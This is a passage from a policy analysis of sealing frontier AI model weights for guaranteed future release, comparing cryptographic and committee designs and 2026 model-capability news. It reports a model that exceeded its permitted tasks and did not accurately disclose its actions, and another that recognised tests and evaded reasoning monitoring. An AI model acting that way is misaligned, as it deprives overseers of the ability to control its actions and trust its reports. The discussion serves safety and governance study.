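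But A gets the 9.5 only if B accepts a promise that A can cancel, and gets nothing if B refuses. A therefore does better with the irrevocable seal if it thinks B is less than 53 per cent (5 divided by 9.5) likely to accept the cancellable promise. If the chance of danger were 10 per cent, the irrevocable seal would be worth nothing to A, and A would not sign.

In Arrow and Fisher's case, the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Hanemann (1985) calls this "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*. Sealed weights mostly fit, because A keeps the original model and continues to use and test it. A will learn about many of the model's dangers whether or not it seals the weights, but if the sealing is irrevocable, A can no longer respond by withholding the key.

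### Who pays for it?

This calculation counts only A's gains and losses. A benefits from being able to stop the release, while B gets a weaker guarantee. B has also made an irreversible decision by giving up its AI programme. If it had kept the programme, it could have waited to see whether A was reliable. B can reasonably object if A asks it to give up that option but insists on keeping the option to stop the release.

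Dennis and colleagues note that a frontier state may see a recipient's dependence as an advantage. A might sincerely want the power to cancel for safety reasons, but that power would also give it influence over B.

Whoever controls an irreversible decision may also ignore the costs to others. *Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource* shows that when investments harm the environment, private investors invest more than would be best for society. With sealed weights, A would cancel too often because it does not bear B's loss. If B could decide alone, it would cancel too rarely, because much of the harm from a stolen or misused model could fall on other countries. Those countries have an interest in someone being able to stop the release, but they may have no say in the agreement.

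A neutral panel could take everyone's losses into account, but only if A cannot control it. The five-member panel described earlier needs four votes to cancel a release. If one release in a hundred would be dangerous and A has a 20 per cent chance of improperly winning over each member, then in 10,000 cases the panel would stop 74 dangerous releases and wrongly deny B the weights 67 times. If A's chance with each member rises to 50 per cent, the wrongful refusals rise to about 1,860. The panel would then be worth having only if a dangerous release did at least 25 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal.

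### What OpenAI learned about Astra

In 2026, OpenAI's view of its own models changed within weeks. The company grades dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, and its earlier models had reached at most the High level in cybersecurity. The next level, Critical, includes models that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests.

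Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical level. In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It had also found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of an operating system. If A had sealed such a model on 6 August for release in 2029, it would have misjudged the danger by one level and been unable to correct the mistake.

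OpenAI still released Astra, but with protections outside the weights, which B would not get with a weights file. OpenAI used classifiers, monitored the model's reasoning, and planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work at first to a small group of testers. The model itself refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests in a test of attempts to get round its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. Even these refusals might not last, because well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they adapt it, as the Centre for Future Generations notes.

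OpenAI changed its plans again in September, when further tests led it to shelve the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model went beyond the tasks it had permission to do and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company had to choose between making the model more persistent with difficult tasks and keeping it within safe limits.

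A replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that it also reached the Critical level. In a test using recent flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, it ran code of its choice in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. However, in a separate evaluation, no model successfully attacked a fully protected target.

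OpenAI found these problems before releasing the models, so thorough testing before sealing might have protected A too. A could also refuse to seal any model that it had not already offered to customers for several months. But a model that behaves better when it recognises a test may pass the inspection at deposit and still cause trouble years later. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. According to OpenAI's system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

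### A harmless model can become more capable

Anyone who opens the file can also train the model further. In June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged it "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" at cyber tasks. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which used the same base model. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that every gain came from *post-training*, the further training developers do after building the base model.

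Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A broader index in *Open-weight models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, placed it six to seven months behind the best closed models. But Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

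An inspector who tested GLM-5.2 in June could not have measured what two months of post-training would add. B may have few specialists left to do post-training, but it would have the whole time the model is sealed to learn from methods others publish.

### How quickly do sealed weights lose their value?

Most sealed models would become outdated quickly. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones on an index that combines many tests. The difference was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The delay was six months on a stricter comparison that required the open model to outscore the closed one.

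Epoch AI warns that these figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed laboratories do not always release their best models. In cybersecurity, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten. If such gaps persist, open models will catch up with a sealed frontier model within about half a year. By the end of a three-year seal, open models could have been ahead of it for more than two years.

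A model can fall far behind while it is sealed. OpenAI released GPT-4, which scores 126 on Epoch AI's index, in March 2023. If someone had sealed it then for three years, DeepSeek-V3, an open model that scores 133, would have overtaken it by December 2024 at the latest. By April 2026, shortly after the seal would have ended, anyone could download Kimi K2.6, which scores almost 152. Progress has also sped up. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a leading model sealed for three years would end up 42 points behind the best.

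Releasing such a model would add little danger and be of little value to B, because criminals and B could already download a better one. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that open models are much cheaper to run. The sealed copy would still be useful if developers stopped publishing strong models, and the Centre for Future Generations notes that it is uncertain how long China's government will let its companies publish them.

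At this pace, the penalty on A also shrinks quickly. If A's loss of 50 in the earlier example fell steadily to zero over six months, even a guaranteed release would stop deterring A after about five months, so A would need to deposit a new model several times a year.

### What changes if AI progress stops?

An international halt would keep the sealed model at the frontier. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would cap training runs at about a quarter of the computing used to train DeepSeek-R1. They think a halt might need to last decades. During that time, B could not train a replacement, and nobody else could lawfully train and publish a much larger model.

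In such a world, B needs the guarantee most, but A also has the most to lose from a regretted release, because the model would stay valuable and dangerous for as long as the halt lasted. Some risks might shrink as software companies fixed the flaws the model could find, but instructions for making a pathogen would not become outdated in the same way. Whoever had the model could also improve it a little, since the draft treaty does not require approval for training runs below 10²² FLOP.

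A partial halt might end before the seal opens. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but could not enforce the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A and B therefore must choose a release date without knowing whether the model will still be dangerous or valuable then.

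### Can several networks make the release more reliable?

A and B can reduce some technical failures without giving anyone the power to cancel. They could use several key-publishing networks so that one theft or closure would not decide the outcome. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each year there is a 0.5 per cent chance that someone steals a network's secret and a 2 per cent chance that the network closes permanently. Over ten years, the chances for one network are:

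Early opening: 1 − 0.995¹⁰ = 4.9 per cent

Failure to open: 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18.3 per cent

With two networks, A could split K into two parts and seal one to each, so that B needs both networks to recover K. Or A could seal all of K to each network, so that B needs only one. With three networks, A could split K into three shares, any two of which are enough to rebuild it.

The table gives the results over ten years, first assuming that the networks fail independently and then assuming that half of each network's risk comes from causes that affect all of them at once.

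| Networks B needs | Early opening, independent | Early opening, half shared | Failure to open, independent | Failure to open, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 4.9% | 4.9% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Both of two | 0.2% | 2.5% | 33.2% | 26.1% |
| Either of two | 9.5% | 7.2% | 3.3% | 10.4% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 2.7% | 8.8% | 12.0% |

Requiring both networks protects A but makes it much more likely that B gets nothing. Requiring only one of the two has the opposite effect. Requiring two of three makes both risks lower than with a single network, but much of that benefit disappears when the networks share causes of failure. For example, the risk of early opening is then almost four times higher than it would be with independent networks.

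Two networks are unlikely to be completely independent. The flaw in drand 2.0 could have exposed every network running that version, including a treaty network. A quantum computer could break all networks that relied on similar elliptic curves. Two networks could also have operators in the same country or depend on the same funder. A and B could reduce these risks by using different software, encryption methods and operators, but they would have to build most of this themselves because drand has no established independent alternative.

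More reliable technology adds only slightly to the risk of regret. Suppose one sealed model in twenty turns out to be dangerous and nobody can stop its release. With one network, the chance that a dangerous model opens on the agreed date is 4.1 per cent. With two of three independent networks, it is 4.6 per cent, while the chance that the model fails to open falls by almost ten percentage points. Whether anyone can cancel the release affects the risk of regret much more than the number of networks does.

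### Five designs compared

The table compares five complete designs. For the last three, it assumes that 15 servers or keyholders share the secret and any eight can release it.

| Design | Early opening | Failure to open | False trigger | Regretted release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-lock puzzle | B has faster hardware than A expected | B's hardware is too slow, or B stops computing | None, because no event matters | Nobody can stop it |
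| Tlock file with a set date | Operators of 12 servers collude, or someone builds a large quantum computer | The network closes or skips the round | None, because no event matters | Nobody can stop it |
| Dead-man switch | Operators of eight servers collude | Operators of eight servers refuse, or A keeps the signal alive while spoiling the service | An accident lasts longer than the time limit | A can stop it by restoring service in time |
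| Event committee | Eight keyholders collude | Eight keyholders refuse, or the arbitrators never rule | The arbitrators accept false evidence | Eight keyholders can stop it by breaking the rules |
| Event committee with capped postponement | Eight keyholders collude | Same as for an event committee | Same, but the parties have more time to agree to cancel | A can delay it up to the cap, and A and B together can cancel it |

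The first two designs avoid false triggers only because they release the weights even if A keeps its promise. A loses little from this if the model is outdated by then, but a great deal if AI progress has halted. A tlock file sealed for one year might therefore be acceptable while free models keep improving. B would gain little from it in normal times, but would have a recent model if other developers stopped publishing theirs.

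In the dead-man design, A can stop the release by giving B the service it was promised. This is much better for B than a veto, which A could use while still leaving B without a service. If A discovers that the sealed model is dangerous, it can stop the release by resuming service with a safer model that meets the agreed standard. A cannot do this if it has lost its data centres or if its own law forbids any service to B.

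The event committee can decide harder questions, such as whether A had a permitted reason to suspend B, and capped postponement adds a delay that A cannot turn into a veto. The last design is therefore the most suitable of the five for a long halt, when a mistake would harm both sides most. But A and B would need keyholders willing to obey the rules for years, and nobody has tested such a committee with a secret as valuable as a frontier AI model.

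### Making a release less regrettable

A and B can also limit the harm a release might do by making B the only recipient. This helps if the key leaks, but not if a hostile government takes over B or a thief copies the decrypted weights.

A could seal a less capable model. It would have to test each dangerous ability separately, because a smaller or cheaper model is not necessarily much safer. OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Sol as the lighter version of GPT-6.2 Astra, but Infobae reports that Sol succeeded in 50.5 per cent of attempts at the browser test, three percentage points less than Astra. Both reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, although only Astra reached the High level for helping to improve AI systems. A would also need to leave a margin for any abilities that post-training might add.

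Short renewable terms would let A replace a model that turned out to be dangerous. If neutral guards held the wrapped key, as in the earlier scheme for renewing old encryption, A could offer a newer or safer model each year in exchange for the old one. If A offered nothing, or only a poor substitute, the old agreement would stay in force. As long as the guards were honest, A could correct a mistake but could not end the guarantee.

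B could also get access in stages. After a ruling against A, B might first use the model in a data centre in a neutral country, where classifiers could still screen requests, and receive the key six months later. Developers already release some models gradually. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios. The Centre for Future Generations wants developers to open their models further only as they show that this is safe.

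The first stage would show how B actually used the model, which A could not learn from its own tests. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) finds that some of the usual conclusions about option value change when a decision-maker can choose how far to go instead of choosing all or nothing. A limited first stage can therefore be worth taking even when A is not ready to release the weights in full. But B needs the later stages to happen on fixed dates unless both sides agree to stop them. If A could decide after the first stage whether B had behaved well enough for the second, B would again be relying on A's promise.
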